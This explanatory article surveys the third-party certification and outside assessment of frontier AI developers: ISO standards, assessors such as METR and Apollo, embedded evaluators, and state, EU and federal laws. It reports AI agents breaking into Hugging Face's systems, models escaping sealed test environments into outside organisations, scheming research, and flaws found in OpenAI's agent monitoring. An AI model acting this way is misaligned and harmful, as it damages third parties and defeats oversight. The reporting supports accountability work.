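# Impartiality, appeals and publication of outcomes in the third-party certification of frontier AI developers

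## What third-party certification is and who takes part in it

Third-party certification is a formal statement by an independent body that a company, process or product meets stated requirements. The certifier is the body that decides whether to certify. Electrical goods, organic food and factory quality systems have carried such certificates for decades, and buyers, insurers and governments rely on them because they cannot inspect everything themselves. In 2026 several laws and bills took up a similar idea for frontier AI developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models. An outside organisation would check whether such a company adequately manages catastrophic risk, such as the risk that one of its models helps someone build a biological weapon or mount a very large cyberattack.

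*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026), a proposal for audits of frontier AI developers, gives the usual argument for bringing in outsiders. Much of the information that bears on a model's safety is confidential, often for good reason, and takes expertise to interpret, so the public cannot tell from published information alone whether a developer is careful. A company that assesses itself has an interest in the result. Financial auditors and product-testing laboratories already see trade secrets under contract and report conclusions that people outside the company can use. The argument does not depend on who makes it, but some of the proposal's authors have a stake in it because they work for organisations that already assess AI models or certify products.

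### First, second and third parties

In a first-party check, an organisation examines itself, as when a restaurant logs the temperature of its own fridges. In a second-party check, a customer examines a supplier, as when a hotel chain inspects the restaurant's kitchen before hiring it to cater. *ISO/IEC 17021-1:2015*, an explanatory article from the American National Standards Institute (ANSI), describes a third-party check as one done by a body with no stake in the outcome. In AI, a first-party check might be a developer testing its own model before release, and a second-party check might be a bank testing a model it is about to buy. In a third-party check, an outside assessor examines the model or the company for the benefit of people other than the developer and its customer.

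ISO (2015), the international standard that the article explains, sets a stricter test for who counts as a third party. The organisation that carries out a certification audit must be independent of both the client and the parties that rely on the certificate. A large customer of an AI developer therefore does not qualify, even if its engineers feel free to criticise the developer. Certifiers can be government bodies or private companies. Private certifiers usually depend on their clients' fees, which the standard lists as a potential threat to impartiality.

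### From testing to licensing

Six words recur in the debate, and people often use them interchangeably.

| Activity | What it is | Everyday example | Counterpart in AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Testing | Measuring a property by a fixed procedure | A laboratory measures the lead in a toy's paint | A laboratory runs a model on a benchmark, a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule |
| Evaluation | Gathering evidence about something, by tests or other means | A surveyor examines a house before a sale | Outside experts probe a model for dangerous abilities and try to get round its safeguards |
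| Audit | Comparing records and practices with set criteria | An accountant checks a company's books | An auditor checks whether a developer ran the tests that it had promised |
| Certification | A third party's formal statement that its object meets stated requirements | An organic label on food | A certificate that a company's system for managing AI meets the standard ISO/IEC 42001 |
| Accreditation | An authoritative body's confirmation that a certifier is competent and impartial | A national body vets the organisation that grants the organic label | An accreditation body vets the certifiers that issue ISO/IEC 42001 certificates |
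| Licensing | A public authority's permission, without which an activity is illegal | A driving licence | The FRONTIER Act, a US bill, would have the Department of Commerce license assessors |

AI researchers mostly use "evaluation" to mean a test of what a model can do, while certifiers use it for all the evidence-gathering that precedes a decision. An auditor can list weaknesses and leave the reader to weigh them, but a certifier has to decide whether to grant a certificate, and a developer that is refused one will want a way to contest the decision. Brundage and colleagues use "frontier AI auditing" to mean both verifying a company's claims and judging its practices against outside standards. Either task could end with a report or lead to a certificate.

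Accreditation bodies assess the certifiers that audit and certify companies. In the United States, the ANSI National Accreditation Board does this; Schwartz Reisman Institute's *Artificial Intelligence Certification* (2024) names the Standards Council of Canada and the United Kingdom Accreditation Service as counterparts elsewhere. How strict these bodies are is a policy choice. A UK government blog post, *Six lessons for an AI assurance profession to learn from other domains* (2023), warns that lenient accreditation invites a race to the bottom in which certifiers pass clients that do not meet the requirements, while strict accreditation keeps out young firms that may have better techniques for testing AI.

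### The steps of a certification

The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) jointly publish ISO/IEC 17065, which sets requirements for bodies that certify products, processes and services. The 2012 edition has been in use for more than a decade (ISO, 2012). The requirements for the products themselves come from certification schemes. Each scheme is a set of requirements, rules and procedures for one kind of product, such as toys or kettles. The scheme's owner may be the certifier itself, a trade association or a public authority.

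Certification begins with an application, which the certifier reviews. The certifier may reject an applicant for repeated past violations, but not for being small. Certifier and client must have a legally enforceable agreement that gives the certifier access to the client's documents, records, sites, staff and subcontractors. The client must also report without delay any change that could affect its ability to meet the requirements, such as a new owner, the loss of key technical staff or a modified product. For an AI company, the departure of the head of safety or further training of a certified model would plausibly count.

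In the evaluation that follows, the certifier selects what to examine and determines how well it meets the requirements. A reviewer then checks whether the evidence is complete and supports a conclusion, and the certifier decides whether to grant certification. ISO treats evaluation, review and decision as separate functions and requires the certifier to identify who has overall responsibility for each. A certificate's scope names the product, the scheme and the standard, including the standard's publication date, so certification against one edition does not show that the product meets the next.

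Schemes differ in what happens after the certification decision. Under some, the certifier continues to test samples from the factory and from shops and to monitor the maker's quality system, which is called surveillance. Under others, it tests one specimen of the type and does no further checks, so a "certified" product may have been tested only once, years ago. In 2022 European Accreditation, the network of Europe's accreditation bodies, considered whether a certifier may maintain a certificate without a new independent review and decision, and concluded that this depends on the scheme's rules.

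When a client fails to meet the requirements, the certifier can suspend or withdraw the certificate. DNV's *Procedure for suspension and withdrawal of certificate* describes how one large Norwegian certifier does this. DNV sends the client its reasons and evidence, sets conditions and a deadline, and normally allows ten working days for a response or an appeal. During the suspension, the certificate is invalid and the client may not advertise it. If DNV then finds that the problem is solved, it restores the certificate; otherwise it normally withdraws it permanently.

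ISO/IEC 17021-1 is the corresponding standard for certifiers of management systems. A management system consists of the policies, roles, records and reviews through which an organisation directs part of its work, such as quality or information security. According to ISO, certification demonstrates that the system conforms to the specified requirements, that it can consistently achieve the organisation's own stated policy and objectives, and that the organisation has put it into effect. ISO adds that every audit relies on sampling, so it cannot guarantee full conformity, and that the certified organisation remains responsible for the results.

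Neither standard has changed much recently. In June 2026, ISO (2015) was still the latest edition of ISO/IEC 17021-1. ISO/IEC 17065 is being lightly revised. A draft amendment, ISO (2025), mostly updates terms and adds a duty for certifiers to identify risks and opportunities in their own management. The responsible committee later decided to issue a consolidated text instead of a separate amendment, according to the Japanese Standards Association's July briefing, *令和8年度 第2回ISO上層委員会 報告会* (JSA, 2026). The German standards body, DIN (2026), invited comments on the final draft until 28 October. At the end of 2026, certifiers are therefore either still using the 2012 edition of ISO/IEC 17065 or just starting to use its successor. None of the announced changes affects the order of the steps.

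### Four things a certifier could certify

Nearly every proposal for AI refers to a frontier AI framework, a document in which a developer sets out how it identifies, measures and reduces catastrophic risk. The developer writes this document itself and can change it. A typical framework names dangerous abilities, describes the test results that would show that a model is close to having them, and commits the developer to certain safeguards at that point. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy and OpenAI's Preparedness Framework are examples.

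Suppose a company promises in its framework to test every new model for how much it could help someone make biological weapons, and to hold back any model that scores above a set threshold. A certifier could certify a *model*, by testing one version and stating that it scored below the threshold. It could certify the company's *management system*, by checking that someone is responsible for the tests, that staff know how to run them, and that the company records and corrects failures. It could certify *compliance with the framework*, by auditing whether the company tested every model before release and held back those that scored too high. Or it could certify the *adequacy of the framework*, by judging whether a company that keeps this promise has reduced the risk enough. For that, the certifier would have to consider whether the tests are the right ones, whether the threshold is low enough,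 and what would happen if someone stole a model before it was tested.

A developer that complies fully with a weak framework can be less safe than one that breaks a demanding framework once. Compliance is easier to check than adequacy because the framework is already written, but a certifier that checks only compliance makes certification easiest for the company that promised least. Judging adequacy requires an external standard, which somebody has to choose. The Schwartz Reisman Institute at the University of Toronto argued in 2024 that standards committees are the wrong place to make that choice. It found that the early standards for managing AI dealt mainly with how companies make and carry out decisions, and did not settle whether the aim was safety, trustworthiness, efficiency or profit. In the institute's view, governments have to set the aim, and certifiers can then check whether companies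 meet it.

Even checking compliance is less familiar to certifiers than it seems when a statute backs the framework. JSA reports that the current ISO/IEC 17021-1 does not cover direct verification that a company obeys the law, because legal sanctions depend on the result. Global ACI, which the world's accreditation bodies formed by merging their two international associations, began work in January 2026 and is still considering whether to enter that field. Some in the profession fear that a hasty move would damage trust in existing certificates.

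### Why a company is harder to certify than a product

A laboratory can test a few kettles of a given type and draw conclusions about the rest, because they are much alike and don't change after leaving the factory. A company has no such specimen to test, so the certifier samples records and interviews staff over a few days. It then vouches for the company's capacity to keep doing what it did during the audit, which is partly a claim about the future.

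In AI, the difference between certifying a product and certifying a company also matters for safety. Brundage and colleagues warn of "abstraction errors", in which an assessor examines one component in isolation and draws conclusions about the whole. They argue that risk arises from the interaction of software, computing hardware and company governance. A model that is never released to customers can still do harm, for example through the developer's internal use, and a certificate for a released model would not cover that risk. Certifying only the company would also leave a gap, since a well-run company can still release an unsafe model.

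Developers also adjust their models and the software around them after release, and Brundage and colleagues expect some audit findings to become misleading within days or weeks. Because AI systems change, ISO/IEC 42007, a guide to designing certification schemes for them, is meant to let schemes combine product certification with management-system certification. In July 2026, JSA still listed the guide as under development.

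### Where matters stand in December 2026

As of December 2026, no dedicated certification of frontier developers' safety appears to exist. The closest available is the ISO/IEC 42001 certificate, which covers how a company manages AI in general but does not establish whether its defences against catastrophic misuse are adequate. Since 2025, a separate standard, ISO/IEC 42006, has applied to the certifiers that issue it. In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues still listed an accreditation programme for auditors of frontier developers, and a public-interest "auditor of auditors" to oversee them, among the things that should be created.

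The designer of a certification scheme has to specify who decides whether to grant a certificate, who vouches for that body, what text or test it applies, and who may change the text as AI changes. The scheme also needs to set out who learns the result, and what recourse is open to a developer that is refused or to an outsider who thinks a competitor or neighbour was certified too easily. ISO requires ordinary certifiers to make public their rules for granting and refusing certificates and for handling complaints and appeals, and to keep most of what they learn about a client confidential. Its principle of openness for management-system certificates covers the news that a certifier has granted, suspended or withdrawn a certificate, but does not list refusals.

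## How outsiders assess frontier AI developers today

Nobody yet certifies the safety of frontier AI developers, but outside organisations test their unreleased models, read some of their internal documents and publish criticism. They can do this only if the developer gives them access. According to Brundage and colleagues, developers usually grant access through one-off contracts whose terms the public rarely sees, and developers can substantially influence the timing, scope and publication of the work.

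OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) contains excerpts from its contracts with outside assessors. Assessors must submit research to OpenAI and get written approval before publishing it. OpenAI says it checks the texts for confidentiality and factual accuracy. Confidential information includes anything the assessor creates or discovers by using an unreleased model, and the terms of the contract. OpenAI offers every assessor compensation, as money or free use of its models, though some decline it. Payment never depends on the results.

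### The main assessors

METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research) is an American nonprofit that studies what AI systems can do without human help and whether developers could lose control of them. It takes no payment from developers for independent assessments but accepts free use of their models (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*). In August 2026, METR announced that it had raised commitments of about $71 million in six months. It tests some models before release, including OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, and reviews the reports in which Anthropic argues that the risk from its models is low.

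These reviews involve a lot of exchange with the company. According to METR (2025), both Anthropic's report and METR's review went through several revisions during the first one. For a later review, METR (2026) received the unredacted report and judged Anthropic's redactions against four criteria, which gave readers an outsider's opinion of what the company had withheld.

METR has published unwelcome findings about Anthropic despite working closely with it. In May 2026 METR (2026) concluded that Anthropic's report on the risks of automating AI research did not adequately support its own conclusion. One objection was that Anthropic relied on a survey about the use of its models, which METR thought provided little evidence because of its sample size, framing and coarse questions. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026) lists the evidence behind the earlier review: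 five passages missing from the public version, a draft of an internal review, and answers to more than two dozen questions. A certifier judging adequacy would have had to refuse a certificate on such a finding. METR had no certificate to refuse, and it went on to review Anthropic's next report in October and November.

METR itself designed the process for a joint exercise with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI in early 2026. The four companies let METR test internal models and read their chains of thought, the intermediate reasoning that a model writes out while it works. METR wrote a private report for each company. Each company could decide which of its non-public evidence METR disclosed, but had no editorial control over the public report. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) explains that METR sent participants a draft one week before publication as notice,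 without asking for approval. The report also acknowledges that METR's dependence on good relations with companies affected the exercise: METR offered them a "silent exit option" and set a relatively high bar for contesting redactions.

Apollo Research specialises in testing whether models scheme, meaning that they pursue their own aims and hide this from their developers. In the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Survey Responses* (2025), OpenAI reported that its assessors, including Apollo and METR, had received early checkpoints of its o3 model (versions saved during training) as well as the final release candidates. OpenAI reviewed Apollo's report on an earlier model, o1, for confidentiality and accuracy before publication. OpenAI offers compensation to all its assessors, including Apollo.

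The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) are government bodies, so their staff do not depend on developers for their salaries, but they do depend on them for access. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* describes voluntary agreements with both. CAISI tested ChatGPT Agent, a system that carries out tasks on a user's behalf, before and after its release. According to TMCnet's *OpenAI Deepens Security Partnerships with US CAISI and UK AISI*, CAISI found two new vulnerabilities, which OpenAI fixed within one business day. UK AISI examined safeguards against biological misuse. It received internal policy documents and model variants with some protections removed, met OpenAI weekly, and produced more than a dozen vulnerability reports. Unlike a single audit, the work had no fixed end. OpenAI published this account itself, so it includes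 only the findings the company chose to report.

### What developers want from outside assessment

The Frontier Model Forum, an association of leading AI companies, has described how its members use outside assessment and what they hope to gain from it, and identifies three functions that it serves.

- *Confirmation* means checking the developer's own work, by repeating its tests, reviewing its methods or examining whether its evidence supports its conclusions. If a model scores just below a danger threshold, for example, an assessor might re-run the tests that produced the score.
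- *Robustness* means testing the same safety claims with methods that the assessor has chosen, including attempts to defeat the model's safeguards.
- *Supplementation* means lending the developer expertise or staff that it lacks, for instance biologists who help design a test of whether a model could assist with a weapon.

OpenAI used confirmation for gpt-oss, a model it planned to release for anyone to download and modify. Its staff had retrained the model to find out how dangerous an attacker could make it. Few outsiders have the equipment to repeat this work, so OpenAI asked outside assessors to criticise the method instead. It recorded which of their recommendations it had adopted and explained why it rejected the others. This takes fewer resources than an independent test, but the assessors have to rely on the developer's own results.

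Supplementation is hard to reconcile with the role of a certifier. A biologist who designs a developer's test has a stake in how others later judge that test, and the rules for certifiers restrict such double roles. The Forum presents supplementation as help for the developer's internal work, which is useful but isn't a check on the developer.

The Forum's members want assessors to receive the minimum information necessary, with protection for training data and model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model). This suits an assessor with a narrow, agreed question but works badly for one looking for problems the developer has not noticed, because neither side knows in advance which information will be necessary. The members also want outside assessment to complement internal assessment, not replace it. The Forum concedes that few organisations can do the work and that no technical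 standards exist for tests of dangerous abilities, which makes results from different assessors difficult to compare. Its report does not cover regulatory compliance assessments.

### The Hugging Face investigations

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. On 28 July METR published a proposal for investigating such events. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that METR wanted companies to log incidents systematically and have the most serious ones studied in more depth, ideally by independent researchers. On 29 July METR agreed terms with OpenAI for two METR employees and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, another AI safety nonprofit, to investigate the break-in.

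The agreement limited the work to seven questions about what the agents had done and why. Six resembled questions in METR's proposal, and OpenAI requested the seventh, on whether the nature of the test had contributed to the behaviour. Wijk and colleagues were not to investigate whether the behaviour was part of a wider pattern, how it had arisen in training, or how effective OpenAI's safeguards, its own investigation and its planned repairs were. OpenAI chose the dates, 26 June to 13 July, although its agents compromised parts of its own infrastructure after that.

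OpenAI initially allowed the investigators two days on its premises. They drafted a report, pointed out gaps in the data, and were invited back twice, for a total of six days. They spoke with nine OpenAI researchers in some depth and read the agents' unredacted transcripts, about 1,300 in all. They could request further data but could not retrieve it from OpenAI's systems themselves. They also could not question the model behind roughly 95% of the agents involved, which OpenAI had withdrawn from its own researchers as well. They took no fee but used free model access worth about $400,000.

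Wijk and colleagues had so little time that they had to leave much of the reading to AI agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol, another model that had taken part in the attack. They report that these agents made errors, often adopted the viewpoint of the agents they were studying, and might conceivably have misled the team. A larger team with more time could have checked more of this work by hand.

OpenAI could redact any non-public information from the published report, apart from a general description of its scope and terms. It limited the published report to thirty verbatim quotations from the agents' reasoning, whereas the private report had more than a hundred. In return, the investigators could open by stating whether OpenAI had removed anything important without the text saying so, and they stated that it had not. OpenAI also commented on the draft, and the investigators changed some of its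 structure, emphasis and tone. They did not see OpenAI's own report on the incident before its publication.

In *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior*, Wijk and colleagues disclose that worry about discouraging developers from inviting outsiders in future affected their judgement calls during drafting and redaction. They stand by their substantive conclusions. Some commenters on the forum LessWrong argued that an investigation on these terms was not independent, because OpenAI could redact the text and could decline to invite the same people again. Another pointed out that OpenAI had twice let the investigators return for more data. The extra visits improved the evidence, but they depended on OpenAI's goodwill, which gave the investigators a reason to be tactful.

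In a separate exercise from 21 July to 11 August, METR and Redwood each sent one researcher to look for weaknesses in the system that monitors OpenAI's internal agents. According to Reuters' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review*, the researchers had access to internal code, documentation and some technical staff, but an escort accompanied them and their OpenAI-issued devices never left the building. They found several new vulnerabilities. OpenAI told them it had patched all those affecting its production safeguards, but they had not verified this. OpenAI received a 61-page report, while the public got a broad summary from which OpenAI could redact sensitive information. With three weeks and access to the code itself, the researchers had more to work with than the investigators of the break-in, but they had less freedom to publish because they could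 not independently disclose the redactions.

### The Irregular tests

An assessor can also do harm by failing to contain the model it is testing. Irregular, a security company formerly called Pattern Labs, tests whether models can carry out cyberattacks. Its assessment of GPT-5 is among those OpenAI has cleared for publication. In 2026, models reached real companies' systems during tests run with Irregular.

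Developers have described several incidents of this kind. According to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*, Anthropic disclosed that its Claude models had reached the open internet from test environments that should have been sealed off, then got into outside organisations' systems. On 4 August OpenAI (2026) announced that two external testing partners had identified incidents in which models went beyond a test's intended boundaries. OpenAI attributed the incidents to the tests' configuration and controls, combined with the models' growing abilities.

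Assessors sometimes run cyber tests with a model's safeguards lowered, to measure what it could do if someone removed them. Isolating the test environment then matters much more than usual. This takes different skills from designing a good test, and an assessor may have one set without the other. The incidents suggest that whoever vets assessors should examine how they contain a model as well as how they measure it. They do not by themselves establish that the contractor was at fault, since a developer may have supplied or approved the configuration.

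The Frontier Model Forum wants assessors to show that they are ready to handle sensitive access, but it describes this mainly as a way to protect the developer's information. That protection matters too, because METR reported that attackers had stolen a key to its account for using public models and had later probed its public infrastructure, though it believes they obtained nothing sensitive.

### Embedded evaluators

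An embedded evaluator is an outside researcher who works inside a developer, with access comparable to an employee's. In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, pledged to bring in such evaluators, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised to do the same. Later that month, six companies signed a voluntary White House document in which they agreed to work with an independent external auditor or evaluator, according to NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026).

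More than 200 AI researchers and evaluators signed an open letter in September about how developers should embed outside evaluators. According to Jefferson Public Radio's *'Evaluators' are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure*, they urged developers to choose evaluators who keep full editorial control and who disclose and mitigate conflicts of interest. They also suggested that each developer admit several groups and give them all the same access as its own safety staff. Tom's Guide reports a further demand, that embedded evaluators have no other significant commercial business with the developer.

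Anthropic's first choice did not meet that last condition. It named the consultancy Accenture, whose AI business, Faculty, would lead the work, and said it would pay for the work directly. Anthropic and Accenture had run a joint business group since December 2025. An evaluator in this position may still do careful work, but its parent company could lose business unrelated to evaluation if the findings are harsh.

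METR's arrangement with Anthropic, announced on 15 October, comes much closer to the letter. Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* describes three tiers of access. Evaluators in the lowest tier carry out narrow investigations and need Anthropic's approval to publish. Those in the middle tier receive more information and can publish without approval, subject to redactions they may challenge in public. METR is in the highest tier, which adds employee-level access. UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access* reports that Anthropic also encourages its staff to share information with METR as they would with colleagues working on the same risks.

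OpenAI's programme began amid a dispute about employees' contact with outside evaluators. In October it dismissed three employees for, in its words, violating its policies on sensitive company information. CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026) reports that two of them believed they were dismissed for how they had communicated with outside evaluators. OpenAI disputed this. On 16 November it signed agreements with four assessors. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, by the blogger thezvi, sets out the terms at length.

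| Assessor and developer | Task | Main terms |
|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Anthropic's risks, incidents and safety practices | Six staff with company hardware and offices; no access to customer data, legally privileged material or model architecture; no company veto, only narrow redactions |
| SecureBio at Anthropic | The chemical and biological weapons chapter of the August risk report | Lowest tier of access; Anthropic approves publication |
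| Faculty at Anthropic | Model evaluations, adversarial tests and checks of whether models behave as intended | Early stage; more limited access and publication rights than METR |
| Apollo at OpenAI | Whether models could covertly work against their developer, and whether safeguards would detect it | Six people for four months; two public reports; OpenAI may redact confidential information, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable |
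| METR at OpenAI | Unwanted behaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) | Access to model versions, training data and monitoring records from that run; METR sets its own priorities within it |
| Transluce at OpenAI | Quality and coverage of OpenAI's tests of model behaviour | Six weeks; no public results on models used only internally |
| Goodfire at OpenAI | Analysis of models' internal workings during training | Findings mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, with some publication |

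Critics object that this is not what Altman promised. In Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, notes that none of the assessors can read OpenAI's internal Slack, where staff talk to one another, and that only two seem able to speak to employees. If an employee who is not on an approved list contacts Apollo, Apollo must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. Someone with a complaint about management would probably think twice. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) points out that OpenAI itself acknowledged that METR's assignment is narrower than the one METR had proposed. (The magazine's parent organisation has sued OpenAI.)

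OpenAI replies that no standards for embedded evaluation exist yet, that it expects to deepen these relationships, and that assessors can ask to speak to people who are not on the list. Apollo may publish what it learns from employees only if OpenAI formally attests to it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines, Apollo can report the refusal and explain how it limits the findings. These terms protect OpenAI against rumour and give readers some warning of a gap, but readers do not learn what the employee said.

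As thezvi observes, the four assignments also don't examine whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices and commitments, which is one of the most basic questions an auditor could ask. METR may publish findings on Anthropic's practices, so its work there could include such a check.

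## Laws, bills and proposals for independent assessment

METR, Apollo and the other outside assessors work with Anthropic and OpenAI at the companies' invitation, and no American law yet requires either company to keep inviting them. Illinois will require yearly independent audits from 2028. California has passed rules for auditors but does not require any developer to hire one. The most detailed scheme, the federal FRONTIER Act, would make outside assessment compulsory nationwide, but as of December 2026 it is still a bill, and one of its two main authors is rewriting it.

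| Scheme | Who is assessed | By whom, and against what | How often | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Illinois SB 315 | Frontier AI developers | An independent auditor; the state's frontier AI safeguards | Yearly | Law; audits start in 2028 |
| California SB 813 | Any AI company that volunteers | An IVO designated by the state, using methods named in its application | No set interval | Law; designation rules due by 1 January 2028 |
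| California AB 1405 | Companies that commission an audit of controls needed to comply with state law | A registered auditor; recognised standards where they exist | No set interval | Law; registration compulsory from 1 January 2029 |
| EU Code of Practice | Signatories whose models pose systemic risk | Outside evaluators, who test for those risks | For each such model, with exceptions | Voluntary; published in 2025 |
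| FRONTIER Act, large developers | Over $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI spending over 36 months | A third party; the developer's own framework | Yearly | Bill |
| FRONTIER Act, very large developers | Over $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over 36 months | A federally licensed IVO; whether benefits outweigh catastrophic risk | At least every six months | Bill |
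| White House Accord | Six companies | An external auditor or evaluator | No legal minimum | Voluntary; signed 29 September 2026 |

### Illinois and California

An auditor can check a developer's compliance only against written rules, which American states have started to introduce. Broadband Breakfast's *Who Determines the Rules, Who Pays for the Infrastructure?* (2026) summarises the main laws. California's SB 53 covers models whose training took more than 10²⁶ computational operations. Developers of these models must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk if their annual revenue exceeds $500 million. New York's RAISE Act requires similar disclosures and creates an oversight office in the state's Department of Financial Services.

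Illinois was the first state to require an outside check. Under SB 315, independent auditors will examine every year whether developers comply with the state's frontier AI safeguards. The audits will not assess whether the safeguards are adequate, but they come close to addressing the question that OpenAI's four November assignments leave out.

Anthropic and OpenAI both took part in the negotiations over the Illinois law. Rebecca Kern, a journalist at The Capitol Forum, told Broadband Breakfast that because of their involvement, a federal law modelled on those of New York and Illinois would meet less resistance from the industry. OpenAI's chief global affairs officer, Chris Lehane, has made a policy of what he calls "reverse federalism", in which states pass matching laws that together set a national standard before Congress acts. The companies know better than most legislators what an auditor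 could usefully inspect, but they also had an opportunity to resist the requirements they would have found hardest to meet.

California's two laws of 9 September 2026 deal with the assessors. One of them, SB 813, creates a voluntary designation, IVO, for auditors that can show expertise in assessing AI risks. CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026) gives the enacted text and earlier versions. The state's Government Operations Agency has until 1 January 2028 to write the criteria and application procedure, and it must convene working groups that include engineers from competing AI companies and AI safety experts. An auditor that wants to become an IVO then submits its qualifications and its proposed benchmarks and methods. The law applies to AI in general, so an IVO could audit only banks' credit-scoring systems and no frontier models. The law expressly does not require developers to engage an IVO or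 undergo an audit in order to operate in California.

Earlier versions of the bill offered developers more legal protection for volunteering. Under the first version about AI, the Attorney General would have designated private bodies, then called multistakeholder regulatory organizations, to certify AI models and withdraw certificates from models that stopped meeting the requirements. A developer sued over injury or property damage could have used the certificate as an affirmative defence, meaning a ground for escaping liability even if the claim is otherwise sound. A later version reduced this to a rebuttable presumption that the developer had taken reasonable care. The enacted law contains neither the certificates nor the presumption. An audit done to a standard identified under the law is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" a case over injury or property damage.

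Suppose a model helps an attacker shut down a hospital's computers and an injured patient sues the developer. The first version could have ended the patient's case as soon as the developer produced a certificate. Under the second, the patient would have had to prove carelessness despite the certificate. Under current law, the court can consider the audit alongside other evidence, including any that the audit was superficial. This protects the injured party from a lenient assessor but gives developers less reason to pay for a voluntary assessment. Some may still want one to satisfy insurers or large customers.

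AB 1405 is compulsory for auditors but not for developers. According to CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), from 1 January 2029 nobody may offer, sell or conduct a "covered AI audit" without registering with the same agency. The term means an audit of the internal controls, processes or systems that an AI system or model needs to comply with state law. To register, an auditor must list the laws under which it works, any accreditations it holds and the standards it applies, and describe its services in at most 500 words. Its audit reports must cover the results, any deficiencies, anything it could not assess, and whether the client followed its own safety protocols, where these fell within the audit's scope.

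Developers will be able to use the register to find out who an auditor is and how the auditor claims to work, but registration falls short of accreditation. The agency must state prominently that registration is not an endorsement, although it can investigate misconduct and remove auditors from the register.

It is unclear which of today's assessors will have to register. California already requires large frontier developers to comply with the frameworks they publish, so an audit of that compliance probably counts as a covered audit. A test of whether a model can help design a pathogen probably doesn't, since it measures the model's ability rather than a control the law requires. METR does both kinds of work and might need to register for one but not the other. An earlier version of the bill would have started in January 2027. With the later date, auditors will be checking compliance in Illinois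 for a year before California opens its register.

Governor Gavin Newsom also issued Executive Order N-9-26, under which expert recommendations were due on 16 November 2026. A later governor can revoke the order without a legislative vote, so it gives less certainty than the two statutes.

### The European Union

The EU's AI Act provides for certification of AI systems for their intended use, not of the developers of frontier models. It uses notified bodies, which are organisations that a member state has designated to check whether products meet EU rules. A notified body may have to assess a high-risk AI system before the provider sells it, for example AI in certain medical devices or some biometric identification systems. For many other high-risk systems, the provider does the assessment itself. If a hospital supplier builds a diagnostic tool on a frontier model, a notified body may examine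 the tool, but its assessment does not cover how the model's developer manages catastrophic risk.

The Act covers frontier AI developers in a separate part on general-purpose AI models, which gives notified bodies no role. The European Commission's AI Office supervises these developers. The Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations. This is a tenth of the threshold in California's SB 53 and the FRONTIER Act, so the European rules can apply to smaller models.

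The general-purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025, is a voluntary way for developers to show that they meet these duties. Developers that sign its safety and security chapter commit to having qualified, independent external evaluators test their models for systemic risks, in addition to their own testing. There are two main exceptions. A developer does not need external evaluators if the model is similarly safe to one that has already gone through the process. Nor does it need them if it searched early and publicly for qualified evaluators and found none, though it must then allow for the added uncertainty in its own risk assessment. The second exception is practical because there are few evaluators, but it also means that a shortage of them weakens the commitment when many models appear at once.

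The case for a code is that nobody has yet agreed on technical standards for these models, and that the Commission can have a code revised faster than the Union can amend a regulation. Evaluators working under the code produce evidence but do not grant or refuse approval. The developer sends its own conclusions to the AI Office.

### The FRONTIER Act

The FRONTIER Act began as part of the Great American AI Act, a discussion draft that Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released on 4 June 2026. Saxena (2026) reports in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* that the draft would have gone to as many as eight House committees, so Obernolte and Trahan split it up. They introduced the part on catastrophic risk as H.R. 9925 on 23 July. LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) lists three sponsors from each party. Under the June draft, according to DLA Piper's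 *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026), the director of CAISI would have licensed the assessors. The July bill gives that task to a new under secretary of commerce for AI security.

Obernolte, a Republican sponsor of the bill, says in Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026) that it would protect Americans from catastrophic risk while giving developers "clear rules of the road". Representative Scott Franklin, also a Republican sponsor, stresses that it applies only to a handful of companies.

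#### Who would be covered

The *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a U.S. House of Representatives bill, sorts developers into three tiers. A frontier developer has trained, or started to train, a model with more than 10²⁶ operations, including any later fine-tuning. A *large* frontier developer has also, together with its affiliates, earned more than $50 million and spent at least $1 billion on AI development over the past 36 months. For a *very large* one, the thresholds are $5 billion in earnings and $10 billion in spending.

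Both conditions have to hold. A company that earned $4 billion and spent $12 billion would count only as large, and would not have to be assessed by a licensed IVO. A laboratory with generous investors but no sales would fall below both upper tiers, however capable its models were. The under secretary could raise the thresholds by regulation but not lower them. That restriction may become a problem, because developers keep finding ways to get the same abilities from less computing power, and a dangerous model could eventually fall below 10²⁶ operations.

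#### Compliance audits for large developers

A large developer would have to publish a frontier AI framework, comply with it, and hire a third party each year to audit its compliance. The auditor would need to have demonstrated competence but would not need a federal licence. It would report whether the developer had substantially complied, describe any material deviations and the reasons for them, and assess internal controls, including whether the senior staff responsible for the framework have the power to carry it out.

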